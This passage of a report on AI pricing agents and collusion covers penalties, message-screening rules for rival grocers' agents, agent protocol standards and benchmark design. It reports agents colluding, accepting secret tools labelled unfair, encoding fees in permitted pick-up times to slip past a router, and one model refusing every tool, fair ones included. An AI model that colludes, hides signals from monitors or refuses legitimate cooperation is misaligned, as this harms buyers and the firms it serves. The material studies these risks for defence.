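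The third row shows the opposite error. Each firm makes only what it can make more cheaply, and buyers pay the competitive price, but the grade is "severe". Specialisation is an understandable reason for suspicion, since a firm that is the only seller of a product is tempted to restrict output. But a fine based only on specialisation would penalise firms for reducing production costs as well as for harming buyers.

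Firms that expect such mistakes may give up useful cooperation. The two sellers who share delivery vans each earn 1,024 per period, compared with 900 if they work separately. If the fine is 100% of profit, they do better to stop sharing once the detector wrongly fines them in more than about 12% of periods, and their buyers then lose 248. With a 35% fine, the threshold rises to about a third of periods. Heavy fines deter collusion even when the detector often misses it, but they also make each false alarm more damaging.

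### A penalty for charging more than average

A regulator could instead build the penalty into how an agent learns. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, simulated two competing platforms that each charge both buyers and sellers and use Q-learning programs to set prices. When a platform's value rose strongly with the number of people using it, the programs reached a collusion index above 0.7.

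The researchers then reduced a program's reward whenever its price exceeded the two platforms' average. The reduction equaled the excess multiplied by a penalty rate. For example, a platform that charges 10 more than its rival is 5 above the average, so at a rate of 0.2 it loses the equivalent of 1 for each potential user on that side of the market. At rates of 0.2 to 0.3, the collusion index fell to about 0.3, the level the programs reached when extra users added no value. Higher rates could push profits below the competitive level.

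Under this formula, two platforms that charge the same price pay no penalty, however high the price. The penalty probably works by making it expensive to raise prices first, since the first platform to do so pays until the other follows. That would have hindered Coles and BP, which regularly raised their petrol prices first in Melbourne. It would do little about pairs of agents that start at the same high price, as Lee's Gemini agents did at $3.00.

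The penalty also falls on a seller whose price is higher because its product is better or costs more to make. The right penalty rate differs from market to market. Chica and colleagues say the method can work only if regulators enforce it. A firm using a ready-made language model may have no learning formula to adjust, in which case the regulator would have to charge the firm instead.

### Protecting the first seller to cut its price

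Fines require someone to identify collusion. Banerjee (2023), in *Combating Algorithmic Collusion*, proposes a rule that an online marketplace could adopt without knowing whether its sellers collude. A seller in a cartel hesitates to cut its price because the others may retaliate, so the rule protects it from retaliation:

1. The marketplace announces the rule and, one period later, records all prices as a baseline.
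2. A seller cuts its price below its baseline. The marketplace records the new price, the quantity sold and the revenue.
3. Other sellers cut their prices in a later period. The marketplace treats this second drop as retaliation.
4. From then on, the marketplace tops up the first seller's revenue to the level it recorded in step 2.

To receive the top-up, the first seller must keep its reduced price in the period when the others retaliate. After that, it must charge a price within the range that the retaliating sellers charged in the previous period. It also can't sell more than it did in step 2. Without the price limits, it could charge a very high price, sell a single unit and leave the marketplace to cover the rest.

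In the standard simulated market, a seller that cuts its price from $1.81 to $1.63 while its rival stays at $1.81 raises its profit from $32.80 to $36.70 in that period. If the rival then retaliates by charging $1.47, the first seller's profit would normally fall to about $20.20. Under a simplified version of the rule, which restores profit instead of revenue, the marketplace pays the first seller the $16.50 difference.

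The first seller can now count on $36.70 whatever its rival does, which is more than it earned in the cartel. Its rival would like the same guarantee, so both want to cut first. Banerjee proves that, for a broad class of cartel strategies, all the sellers drop to the competitive price at once. Nobody gains by going lower, so the second drop never happens and the marketplace pays nothing. A government guarantee of bank deposits works similarly, because savers who trust it have no reason to rush to withdraw their money. The sellers must likewise trust the marketplace to pay, even though it would prefer not to once someone has cut a price.

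Banerjee tested the simplified rule on 108 pairs of Q-learning programs that had already learned to collude. After the programs had practised under the rule, the average price fell from $1.69 to $1.59. This removed about 47% of the excess over the competitive price of $1.47, although in theory the rule should remove all of it. The marketplace never had to pay a top-up. The simplified rule requires an estimate of each seller's costs, but it still removed 26–28% of the excess when the estimate was 10% too low or 25% too high.

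These simulations kept costs constant. In a real market, the wholesale price of a product might fall, one seller might pass on the saving first, and the others might follow. The marketplace would then owe the first seller a top-up even though nobody had colluded, and the rule as written has no end date.

Sellers might also stage two small price cuts and share the top-up. Banerjee replies that no court would enforce such a deal because it would be illegal. This is not very reassuring, since cartels collude without court enforcement, and so did the bidding agents in the auctions Ghaemi describes.

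When there are several marketplaces, a cartel can punish a price-cutter on any marketplace where the rule doesn't apply. The marketplaces could adopt the rule jointly, but those that earn a commission on sales may prefer high prices. Banerjee suggests that legislators could then require it.

### Advance orders from buyers

In the May 2026 version of this work, *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, Banerjee replaces the top-ups with orders from buyers. Buyers commit part of their future purchases at a price well below recent ones, and a seller that accepts keeps those orders for a fixed time.

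In Banerjee's example, petrol costs a station 1.00 per unit and has been selling for 1.80. Buyers commit to making half their purchases at 1.56. A price war that would have cut the station's profit to 0.20 now leaves it with 0.38, because it still earns 0.56 a unit on half the demand.

Banerjee trained 100 pairs of deep-learning programs with these orders and 100 pairs without them. The orders lowered the average price from $1.65 to $1.56, which again removed about 47% of the excess over the competitive price. When the sellers had different costs, the orders removed 36%. Orders were active in only 10 of the 100 final runs with the scheme, so the programs had mostly learned to price lower during training. Banerjee also forced one seller to make a large price cut, much as Tran and Yu did. On average, the cut lost money without the orders and made money with them.

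This version needs no payments from the marketplace, but it suits goods that people buy repeatedly, such as petrol or generic medicines. Banerjee suggests linking the contract price to a public index of costs, which would also help separate a genuine price cut from an ordinary fall in costs.

A marketplace could instead promote whichever seller is cheaper. Banerjee points out that in simulations one such rule sends 70% of customers to the favoured seller, which could be more than that seller can supply. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Mibuari and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to design rules for which products and prices a marketplace promotes.

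All of these trials used programs that learn by trial and error. Most of the language-model agents that kept prices high in Tran and Yu's tests did so without threatening anyone, so protection from retaliation would give them no new reason to lower their prices.

### Agents that report each other

Idowu and colleagues class Banerjee's original rule as a form of leniency, the policy of sparing the first cartel member to confess. Leniency has a good record among human firms. The truck maker MAN revealed a European cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the European Commission fined other members €2.93 billion in 2016. Under Banerjee's rule, however, nobody has to confess, because the marketplace can detect a price cut directly.

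Reports from agents need checking, because an agent that earns a bounty, or gains customers when a rival is suspended, has a reason to make false accusations. If one pair of sellers in twenty colluded, every pair were reported, and an automatic check confirmed 90% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones, about two-thirds of the confirmed reports would be false.

A program that has learned from experience to keep its price high may contain no representation of an agreement. It would then have nothing to report, and an offer of immunity would have no effect on it. Idowu and colleagues therefore want reporting schemes that don't assume an agent knows it is colluding.

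### Penalties for agents that can be copied

Immunity is worth having only if the agent would otherwise face a real penalty. An agent may be able to escape its penalty because its developer can copy it, alter the copy slightly and register it as new at almost no cost. In an example from Idowu and colleagues, a penalised "Model A" returns as "Model A.1" after a 1% change to its parameters. There is no accepted standard for how much an agent must change before it counts as a new one.

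This problem did not arise in the trial by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues because the same two firms stayed in the market throughout each run. If a firm could have replaced a penalised agent and started again with a clean record, no penalty could have cost it more than the replacement. The first sanction took effect after about five rounds on average. Dividing the market completely for five rounds earns a firm about 1,780 more than competing, so a new registration would have to cost at least that much to make repeated replacement unprofitable.

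Penalising the principal, as competition law already does, would be simpler, since a firm is harder to replace than its software. The marketplace would then have to know who is behind each agent. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point to proposals for permanent cryptographic identities, which would let an agent prove that it is the same one as before. That proof doesn't show whether its owner has other agents, so the marketplace would also need to link each identity to a person or company.

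The penalty record also has to be kept when the model is replaced, because Cahyono's experiments suggest that the old agent's notes may keep the collusion going.

One proposed market-design measure conflicts with this need for stable identities. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents changing pseudonyms, so they can't recognise a former partner or punish one that broke an agreement. A marketplace could reconcile the two by keeping a permanent record of each agent's owner and showing only the pseudonyms to other agents. Changing pseudonyms would also prevent honest agents from choosing partners that had been reliable before.

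## Rules for messages between agents, derived from the legal tests

Fines, top-ups and advance orders all change what agents gain by colluding. A firm or platform can also check messages between agents before they are sent, using the questions that courts and competition authorities ask when rival firms exchange information. Applying those questions to agents is reasoning by analogy. No existing standard requires it, and a message could pass every check and still be unlawful.

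### Two grocers who share vans

Suppose Harland and Poole are rival grocers in the same town. Each uses an AI agent to organise its home deliveries, and they share a fleet of vans to save money. An independent haulier owns the vans and runs a router, a program that decides which van goes where.

In the morning, Harland's agent tells the router which shops have crates waiting for pick-up that day, how many crates there are, and when they will be ready. The router replies with only a van assignment: van 7, 2.10 pm, 22 crates. Poole's agent does the same, and neither agent sees the other's message. In the afternoon, Poole's agent asks Harland's what it will charge for delivery next week, and Harland's agent refuses to answer.

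| Check | Today's pick-up points, sent to the router | Next week's delivery fees, sent to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Do the principals compete? | Yes | Yes |
| What is the subject? | Logistics, but close to sales | Price |
| How recent and detailed is it? | Current, one firm's figures | Future, one firm's figures |
| Who receives it? | Only the router | The rival |
| Does the joint task need it? | Yes | No |
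| Would a less revealing form do? | Crate numbers, without products or order values | No form is acceptable |
| Result | Send | Refuse |

The pick-up points pass because the vans can't run without them and the rival never receives them. They still do badly on some of these checks, since they are current, they concern a single firm, and crate numbers are a fair guide to sales. If Harland's agent sent the same message directly to Poole's, it would fail. A planned fee fails in any case, because it reveals the firm's plans to a competitor and no van route depends on it.

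The UK government made a similar distinction early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when it relaxed competition law so that supermarkets could share vans, stock and staff (Defra, *Competition laws relaxed to allow supermarkets to feed the nation*, 2020). *The Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* (UK Government, 2020) let grocers tell each other about daily stock levels and shortages, and let logistics companies share the capacity and destinations of their vehicles. Neither group could share anything about costs or prices. Firms had to notify the government of each agreement within 14 days, and the government had to publish a register.

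This emergency measure allowed some things that would be risky in normal times. A grocer that knows its rival has run out of flour can charge more for its own.

### Putting the questions into software

To decide whether two principals compete, an agent has to know who they are and keep a list of competitors. The list should include firms that might soon enter the market, because the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors also cover potential rivals. A firm can be both a supplier and a rival, such as a farm that sells eggs to Harland and also delivers its own food boxes to the same streets. Harland's agent can discuss the egg order with the farm's agent, but not either firm's plans for home delivery. If an agent can't tell whether a firm is a competitor, it should assume that it is.

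Searching for words such as "price" would not reliably identify a message's subject. A message saying that Harland's vans will be half empty on Monday reveals expected sales without mentioning them. Under the Commission's guidelines, information exchange includes sharing raw data, processed data and information passed through a platform or an algorithm, so sharing a fee still counts if the fee is encoded or summarised.

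Public information needs some care too. HSF Kramer's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange* (2023) explains that exchanging public information can still reduce uncertainty if the exchange is more frequent or more detailed than the published version, or adds comments. Poole's agent can look up Harland's current delivery fee on Harland's website, so it has no need to ask Harland's agent, whose answer might include a remark about how long the fee will last.

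Necessity is the hardest check to automate, because a capable agent can find a reason for almost anything. Poole's agent could argue that low delivery fees bring in more orders, so the grocers must compare fees to hire enough vans. But the haulier only needs a rough estimate of orders, which each grocer can send it as a range.

To avoid repeating this argument daily, the two firms' lawyers could agree in advance on the fields a booking may contain, such as the shop, the number of crates, the time and whether the food needs refrigeration. The agent would refuse or hold anything else. The firms would then bear the burden of justification, as they do in law.

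For the last check, the Commission suggests ranges or totals, less frequent reports, and an independent trustee that collects figures from several firms and passes on only combined figures. The router goes further than a trustee because it doesn't pass on even the combined figures.

### What a total gives away

If Harland and Poole share a total, such as the number of orders the vans carried yesterday, each can work out the other's number. If the total was 500, Harland can subtract its own 180 orders and learn that Poole had 320.

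Under the Commission's guidelines, members of a data pool should in principle see only their own data and the final combined figures, according to Simmons & Simmons' *What's in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?*. In a pool of two, each member could then work out the other's data. HSF Kramer's overview adds the missing condition that nobody should be able to attribute the combined figures to a particular firm.

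Adding a third grocer may not help much. If the new grocer is a corner shop with about 20 orders a day, Harland can still estimate Poole's orders at about 300. The old American safety zone dealt with this by capping each contributor's share of the total.

Answers that are harmless separately can also reveal a rival's figures when an agent combines them. Suppose ten grocers use the vans, but only Harland and Poole deliver in the harbour district. Harland's agent asks for the total number of orders in the whole town, and then for the total without the harbour. If the answers differ by 40 and Harland had 15 orders there, its agent can work out that Poole had 25. A program that checks each request separately would miss this, so the program needs to keep a record of its earlier answers.

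Even the haulier's bill can reveal the total number of orders. Suppose the two grocers know that the vans cost £1,500 a day and that the haulier divides this equally among the orders. On a day with 500 orders, Harland pays £3 for each. Its agent can divide 1,500 by 3 to get the total, then subtract Harland's own 180 orders to find the other grocer's 320. The haulier could instead fix a charge per order months ahead, keeping the surplus on busy days and bearing the loss on quiet ones.

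The router's replies need the same attention. If a van holds 60 crates and the router sends Harland a reply showing room for 22, Harland can work out that Poole has loaded 38. The reply should give Harland a loading time but not the remaining space. Checking messages won't stop someone at Harland's shop from counting the crates already in the van, so the haulier would have to screen those off or load Harland's crates itself.

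In each case, the test is what the recipient could work out from the message and everything else it knows. Hiding individual firms' figures in a large total isn't always enough to prevent collusion, because in Awaya and Krishna's model a cartel can use the total to detect that someone has cheated.

### Refusing, logging and reporting

When Poole's agent asks about next week's fees, Harland's agent should always reply, in the same words, that it doesn't discuss fees with competitors and is ready to continue with the van bookings. If Harland's agent discussed fees when they were staying the same and refused only before an increase, Poole's agent could infer the increase from the refusal.

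The agent then records the request, the sender, the time and its own reply in a log that it can add to but not edit. It also reports the request to its principal, who may want to complain to Poole or speak to a lawyer.

An unsolicited disclosure is more serious than a question. Suppose Poole's agent announces that its fee will be £4.50 from Monday. EU law generally presumes that a firm that receives such information and stays silent takes it into account. Simmons & Simmons list chat messages and entries in a shared algorithmic tool among the ways a firm can receive it. Crowell & Moring's *When Talking Things Through Is the Problem, Not the Solution* advises firms that do to distance themselves explicitly.

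Harland's agent should therefore object to the message, not just delete it. If the agent only deleted it, Harland would have to argue that nobody had read it, as some of the Lithuanian travel agencies did in the *Eturas* case. It isn't clear whether an automatic objection would count as public distancing, so a person at Harland should follow it up.

Reporting the message carelessly could complete the leak. If the agent forwards the £4.50 figure to the manager who sets Harland's delivery fees, that manager learns what Poole will charge. The agent should send the full message to a lawyer or compliance officer and tell the manager only that a competitor sent something improper. For the same reason, a separate program should screen incoming messages before the agent that sets fees can read them.

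If that agent reads the figure anyway, Harland can restore the agent from a copy saved before the message arrived, which it couldn't do with an employee. Cahyono's experiments suggest restoring the whole memory, because agents often kept colluding after losing only part of it. The original message should stay in the log, where investigators can find it but the agent can't.

Linklaters recommends several of these precautions to companies that use agents, including audit logs, clear procedures for escalating problems, and compliance agents that monitor other agents. They work best when the principal wants to obey the law, because a principal that hopes to collude can ignore the reports and discard the log. The haulier should therefore keep its own copy of whatever passes through its system.

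### One supplier working for both grocers

Harland and Poole may well rent their agents from the same company. If they do, that company has to prevent the agent that advises Harland from reading Poole's figures. An instruction to keep each client's secrets would not be enough, because information can influence a decision without appearing in a message. An agent that knows Poole will charge £4.50 could recommend £4.50 to Harland without mentioning Poole.

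Keeping clients' information separate means running a separate copy of the agent for each client, with its own conversation history, notes and documents. Labelling each file by client offers little protection if the same agent can open them all. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, notes that Agent2Agent (A2A), a widely supported standard for messages between agents, identifies a server's clients by a label with no defined format. The supplier has to build the separation.

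Training is harder to deal with. If the supplier trains its next model on both grocers' records, the model might learn that Harland cuts its fee whenever orders fall below 150 a day. Poole's agent could then use this pattern without opening Harland's files, and erasing the agent's notes wouldn't remove it. The RealPage settlement lets the company train models on other landlords' older data but not use their private data when generating prices. In a town with two main grocers, though, almost any pattern describes one firm or the other, so the supplier would do better to leave both firms' records out of the training data.

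The supplier also needs to separate the staff who work for competing clients. A consultant who helps both Harland and Poole set their delivery fees can pass information between them. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new Horizontal Guidelines* describes using clean teams and trustees to control who sees such information, and technical measures to stop members of a data pool from accessing each other's sensitive data.

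A supplier can test the separation by replacing Harland's records with invented ones and asking Poole's agent the same questions. A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the test needs many runs with each set of records. If the answers differ between the two sets by more than that normal variation, information from Harland's records is reaching Poole's agent.

Even if the two grocers' data is kept completely separate, they still use the same model, and its two copies could respond to a wet weekend with the same fee increase. The OECD distinguishes competitors that share data from competitors that share a program's pricing logic. It reports that authorities see either as a possible basis for a hub-and-spoke case if the firms know, or should know, that they are relying on a common tool to reduce competition.

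### What agent communication standards contain

The A2A protocol has no check of the kind described here. Google published it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, and IBM merged a rival protocol into it in August. More than 150 organisations now support A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which has since taken it over.

*Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open project that builds identity tools for agents, explains what version 1.0 of the A2A standard (released in March 2026) does and doesn't define. An A2A message contains its content and some identifying numbers, but it has no field for the operation the sender wants, so the recipient infers this from the text. The standard requires each agent to check whether a caller has permission, but leaves the rules to whoever builds the agent. The purpose of a joint task is also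 written in ordinary prose, so a program has no precise definition to use when checking whether the task needs a given message.

Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* comes closest to a message check. It tells developers to avoid sending or requesting unnecessarily sensitive information and to keep audit trails. The laws it gives as examples concern privacy and health records, and it doesn't mention competition law. *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) similarly focuses on payment credentials and identity documents. A draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards, calls for a traceable history of agents' actions and for permissions that depend on how sensitive the data are, with core business secrets as one example.

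These measures protect a secret from people who have no permission to see it, but in a cartel, the firm that owns the secret wants its rival to have it. Harland's agent could verify the identity of Poole's agent, obtain both firms' permission and send next week's fees over an encrypted connection. The exchange would be secure, but the people paying for delivery would still be worse off. Encryption would also prevent a platform from reading the message, so the checks would have to run where the message is sent or received.

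Parts of these standards would still be useful. An agent can publish a signed description of itself, and AGNTCY's digital badges let others verify which organisation issued it. This identifies the agent's principal but not the principal's competitors. A more recent draft, IETF (2026), would let other systems see whom an agent is acting for when they decide what to allow, and would keep that information in the audit trail.

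A2A also lets an agent pause mid-task to ask for authorisation. If the agent that gave it the task is working for another agent, the request can pass up the chain until it reaches a person. Harland's agent could use this when a message is neither on the approved list nor clearly improper. A lawyer should give the approval, since a sales manager may want to exchange fee information with Poole. Nobody should be able to approve a message about planned fees.

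Developers could add the missing field as an A2A extension without changing the standard. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the sender declares the operation it wants and the resources involved. The declaration could only narrow what the sender may do, and the recipient would still compare it with the actual request. AGNTCY's example is a request to restart a payment service. A version for the grocers could declare the subject, the dates and the permitted recipients, and the router would reject a message declared as "today's pick-up points" if it also contained a fee.

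No such extension exists yet. Agents that don't support an extension ignore it, so the haulier would have to make support for it a condition of using the vans.

### Collusion that needs no messages

Even if every check worked, Harland's and Poole's agents could watch the delivery fees on each other's websites and learn to keep them high. Agents with no way to communicate have done much the same in simulated markets. In a small experiment in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025), two firms run by Google's Gemini chose how much of two products to make. Firms given instructions about efficiency had divided the products between them after two rounds, while firms told to dominate and undercut their competitor took five rounds to specialise partially.

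Jain and Kiran describe only one ten-round session for each set of instructions and report no prices, so buyers may not have lost anything. But a message filter could not have affected the result, because the firms sent no messages.

Sharing vans gives two rivals a new communication channel and a reason to use it every day. The checks are meant only to stop this channel from making collusion easier than it would have been without the shared vans.

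Agents might also hide signals in permitted messages. Suppose Harland's agent can choose any of 12 ready times for each pick-up. Three pick-ups allow 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 combinations, enough to encode any fee from £0.00 to £9.99. If Poole's agent received the ready times, it could decode the fee. With the router in between, Poole's agent sees only when its own vans will come. Harland's choices still affect those times slightly, so the router makes the signal much harder to read but may not remove it.

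### When the router becomes a hub

The router has data on where both grocers' customers live and how much each grocer sells every day, which is more than either grocer has. If the haulier also offered advice on delivery fees, it would be in the position of the pricing-software companies that US courts have considered. According to the OECD, an intermediary is a concern if its design makes information more useful for predicting or monitoring rivals, not simply because it exists.

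The haulier should therefore have no role in pricing. It should charge for its vans rather than take a share of the delivery fees, because a share would give it a reason to want higher fees. It should also delete the orders once it has settled the bills and any complaints. The EU's Data Governance Act sets comparable duties for companies that pass data between others. According to the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, these companies must give competitively sensitive information the highest level of security and tell the data's owners without delay about any unauthorised access. A van router might fall outside that Act, but the grocers could write the same duties into their contract.

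A router can divide a market without any price information. Suppose the cheapest routes give Harland the best delivery times in the north of the town and Poole the best times in the south. Customers would switch to whichever grocer came at a convenient hour, and each firm would soon have most of the customers in its half of the town. This would happen even though the plan was designed only to save fuel and every message passed. To prevent this, the haulier would have to compare the delivery times it offers the two grocers in each district, and accept slightly longer routes to keep those times similar.

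### Rules that bind only one side

In Melbourne, petrol margins rose after Coles lost its detailed view of rivals' prices while those rivals could still see most of Coles's prices. The haulier could cause the same problem if it had been sending both grocers an hourly report of the delivery fees they were charging, then stopped Harland's copy to punish Harland for breaking a rule. Harland could no longer respond quickly when Poole cut its fee by a few pence. Poole would know this and might not cut any further.

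The haulier should end the report for both firms at once, although the imbalance matters less if their fees are easy to look up online.

An agent that runs the checks alone should refuse to receive planned fees as well as to send them. A firm that keeps exchanging planned fees until its rivals agree to stop is taking a considerable legal risk. The Melbourne evidence does not justify waiting, because it concerns current prices.

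### Filters that stop useful messages

A strict filter can make cooperation so slow that the firms give it up. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* warns that heavy sanctions may make agents too cautious to cooperate even when cooperation is legitimate and efficient.

Suppose the grocers' agents send 1,000 messages a day, two of which are improper, and a language model screens them all. If it catches nearly every improper message and wrongly stops 2% of the rest, it would hold up about 20 useful messages a day to catch two improper ones. Some of the useful messages could be urgent, such as a warning that the refrigeration in van 7 has failed.

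Most messages don't need this kind of judgement. If 950 of them are bookings that contain only the agreed fields, a simple program can check the fields and send the bookings straight to the router. The language model then reads only the other 50 and wrongly stops about one a day, which a person can review in a few minutes. The firms could also agree on standard forms for breakdowns, road closures and food-safety recalls, so that these messages never have to wait.

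A rule based on dates alone would be simpler but would block too much. Banning all messages about next week would stop the agents from exchanging next week's fees, but it would also stop the haulier from learning how many vans to hire for a bank holiday. Instead, each grocer can send the router an estimate to the nearest 50 orders, and the router can book the vans without telling either firm the number.

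## How to test agents for collusion without penalising useful cooperation

A firm that installs a message filter needs to know whether its agents still collude and whether they still cooperate over the vans. If the firm tested only for collusion, an agent that ignored every message from a competitor would get a perfect score.

### The sellers' gain and the buyers' loss

Most pricing experiments score agents with the collusion index:

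(profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

In the two-seller market with a unit cost of 10, the sellers together earn 1,800 under competition and 2,025 as a monopoly. If they sell 50 units, the price is 50 and they earn 2,000, so the index is 200 ÷ 225, or 0.89. A second measure is the change in third parties' surplus from the competitive baseline. Here the buyers' surplus falls by 550, from 1,800 to 1,250.

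The table shows why a tester needs both figures.

| What the sellers do | Unit cost | Units sold | Profit | Index on the old baseline | Change in buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict output slightly | 10 | 50 | 2,000 | 0.89 | −550 |
| Restrict output too much | 10 | 40 | 2,000 | 0.89 | −1,000 |
| Restrict output far too much | 10 | 30 | 1,800 | 0 | −1,350 |
| Share vans and compete | 4 | 64 | 2,048 | 1.10 | +248 |

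Profit peaks at 45 units and falls if sellers cut output further. Sellers who cut it to 30 units therefore get the same index as honest competitors, although buyers lose three-quarters of their surplus. The last row has the opposite problem, because the index is 1.10 even though buyers gained 248. It drops to 0 once both ends of the scale are calculated with the new cost.

Agents overshoot in practice. Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, put pairs of agents built on a small DeepSeek model into the standard simulated pricing market. Agents told to maximise profit charged $1.67 on average, with an index of 0.44. When their instructions also said to avoid collusion, the index fell to 0.19, but the average price rose to $1.90. Adding a definition of a cartel lowered the index to 0.01 and raised the average price to $2.07.

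If both agents had charged those average prices throughout, buyers' surplus would have been about $54 per period with the first instructions, $35 with the second and $23 with the third. It would be $72 under competition and $33 under a monopoly. The results varied a lot between runs, and similar instructions worked better with GPT-5.4.

Adding up everyone's gains and losses can hide harm to third parties. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025), which concerns organisations that train a model together without pooling their data, defines a "Price of Cooperation" as the proportional change in total welfare when a group starts to cooperate. A positive figure counts as benign. This measure correctly classifies the plain monopoly (−16%) and shared vans (+14%). But if sharing vans cut the unit cost to 1 and the sellers also fixed output like a monopoly, they would earn 2,450 and buyers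 would get 1,225. Total welfare would rise by 2%, so the arrangement would count as benign even though buyers had lost 575. Tests therefore need to report third parties' surplus separately.

### Whose gains existing benchmarks count

In *CoopEval*, models play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, with added mechanisms such as binding contracts. The benchmark records only the players' payoffs.

The two-seller market can be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each seller sells either 22.5 units (half the monopoly output) or the competitive 30. Each earns 1,012.5 if both restrict output and 900 if neither does. If only one restricts, it earns 843.75 and its rival earns 1,125. Restricting output is the cooperative move, so a benchmark that doesn't measure the effect on buyers would reward a cartel. The Arena version of Vending-Bench also leaves out that effect, because it scores each agent only on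 its own bank balance.

*EconEvals* (2025) includes a test of collusiveness based on the pricing market that Fish and colleagues used. It separately scores whether a model can find the most profitable price when it has no competitor. This check is useful because an agent that can't may look competitive by accident. A score for how collusively sellers behave doesn't measure how much buyers lose. Lee's experiment with mixed models is one of the few that report buyers' surplus directly.

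Some benchmarks measure harm to third parties inside the game. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of agents that allocate software tasks, transfer hospital patients or schedule meetings. It measures whether a small group within the team does better than the other members, each compared with the best it could have achieved by changing its own action. The score leaves out effects on people outside the team, such as the software's customers.

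Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, come closest to testing both sides. They offered twelve models secret tools for use in multi-player games, such as a private channel to one other player, and explicitly told them that the tools were unfair to everyone else. Ten models accepted at least 98% of the time. In games between four smaller models, players in the resulting alliances gained lasting score leads over the excluded players.

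The experiment also included fair tools that every player could use. Qwen2.5-72B refused all the unfair tools and accepted all the fair ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every tool. A test with only unfair tools would have scored the two models the same.

Both models' refusals depended on how the offer was worded. When it described the private channel neutrally, Qwen accepted 58% of the time and Claude accepted every time, although the channel would have affected the other players in the same way. The fair tools gave advice and didn't involve working with anyone, so this experiment doesn't show which models would turn down useful cooperation.

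### Pairing harmful tasks with helpful ones

A fuller test set would pair tasks that share a setting, principals and style of wording but differ only in how coordination affects third parties.

| Setting | Coordination that helps third parties | Coordination that harms them |
|---|---|---|
| Two grocers share vans | Agree on loading times | Agree on delivery fees |
| Two builders bid for public contracts | Bid together for a bridge that neither could build alone | Take turns to win contracts that either could do alone |
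| Two clinics employ nurses | Accept each other's training records, so nurses can change jobs easily | Agree on a maximum wage |
| Two firms sell accounting software | Agree on a common file format | Agree not to sell to each other's customers |

The tester sets the costs and demand, and so knows what third parties would get if the agents acted independently. The tester should word each offer in several ways, none of which labels it unfair or illegal. The Competition and Markets Authority suggests that firms test pricing tools with different prompts.

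Some tasks should combine useful cooperation with an opportunity to collude. For example, Poole's agent might offer to share vans and suggest a common delivery fee in the same message. The best response is to agree to share vans but reject the common fee. Rejecting both is a smaller mistake than accepting both.

Each agent then gets one score for missed collusion, the share of harmful arrangements it joins, and another for refused cooperation, the share of helpful arrangements it turns down. A single accuracy score would hide the difference between these two kinds of error. If half the arrangements are harmful, an agent that accepts everything and an agent that refuses everything both score 50%.

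The tester can also weight each mistake by how much it costs buyers. In the two-seller market, buyers lose 787.5 when the sellers form a plain monopoly and miss out on 248 when the sellers fail to share vans. If both kinds of offer are equally common, an agent that joins 10% of cartels and refuses 20% of van schemes costs buyers about 128 per pair of offers. An agent that never joins a cartel but refuses 60% of van schemes is worse for buyers, costing them about 149. If cartel offers were twice as common, the ranking would reverse. Nobody has good figures for how often agents will receive each kind of offer, so a report should also give both unweighted scores.

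An agent may also fail at a helpful task because it can't do it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes experiments in which some models withheld help they could have given at no disadvantage to themselves, despite instructions to cooperate. More capable models sometimes helped less. Models that understood the task but wouldn't help did so more when given tiny incentives, while models that struggled to carry it out did better with an explicit protocol. A tester could repeat a failed van task with step-by-step booking instructions. If the agent now succeeds, it probably wasn't refusing before.

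### Changing one thing at a time

These scores measure whether third parties lose, but not how the agents cause the loss. To find out, a tester can save a running market, change one thing in a copy and compare the two.

A tester can close the sellers' communication channel, or filter it so that only van bookings get through. If the sellers have been using the channel both to share vans and to fix output, closing it raises buyers' surplus from 1,152 to 1,800. Filtering it raises the surplus to 2,048, provided the sellers go back to competing. Comparing the two results shows how much useful cooperation a ban would destroy. If prices stay high even without the channel, as they did in Anthropic's pricing game, the agents don't need messages to coordinate.

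Nakamura and colleagues ran the reverse experiment. They gave two members of a team a private channel in addition to the public one, without telling them to collude. The pair's advantage over the rest of the team grew with 11 of the 19 models tested. This is weak evidence, because if the channel made no difference and each result were a coin toss, the advantage would grow with 11 or more models about a third of the time. The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from that of secrecy. A comparison with a second public channel of the same size would help separate them.

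They also found agents that used their messages to plan collusion but often didn't carry it out, so a tester who reads only the messages may accuse the wrong agents. Agents' written reasoning may also fail to reveal collusion.

Replacing one partner shows whether collusion depends on a particular pair. Cahyono replaced one of two agents that approved each other's unverified work, and also replaced both for comparison, since two newcomers might start colluding anyway. With the reward still available, GPT-6-Luna pairs that kept one experienced agent were colluding again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both were new. With DeepSeek, all 15 pairs of newcomers colluded within five episodes, so keeping an experienced agent couldn't make collusion more common.

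Cahyono tried the same method in two simulated markets and got no usable result, because new agents didn't start out competitive. If new agents also charge high prices, a high price after a replacement doesn't show what the remaining agent has learned. Anyone using this test on pricing agents should first check that pairs of new agents compete.

The third intervention is to force one agent to cut its price and watch for punishment, as Tran and Yu did. This test needs controls. When they ran identical copies of a market, models on their own servers gave the same answers in both copies 94–98% of the time, but models accessed through OpenAI's service did so only 23–45% of the time. This variation makes a real response harder to detect, so the tester needs more runs. Tran and Yu also included agents instructed to punish, to confirm that the test would catch them, and agents that considered only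 the current period, to see how sellers respond when they have no reason to punish.

### Auditing an algorithm from its own records

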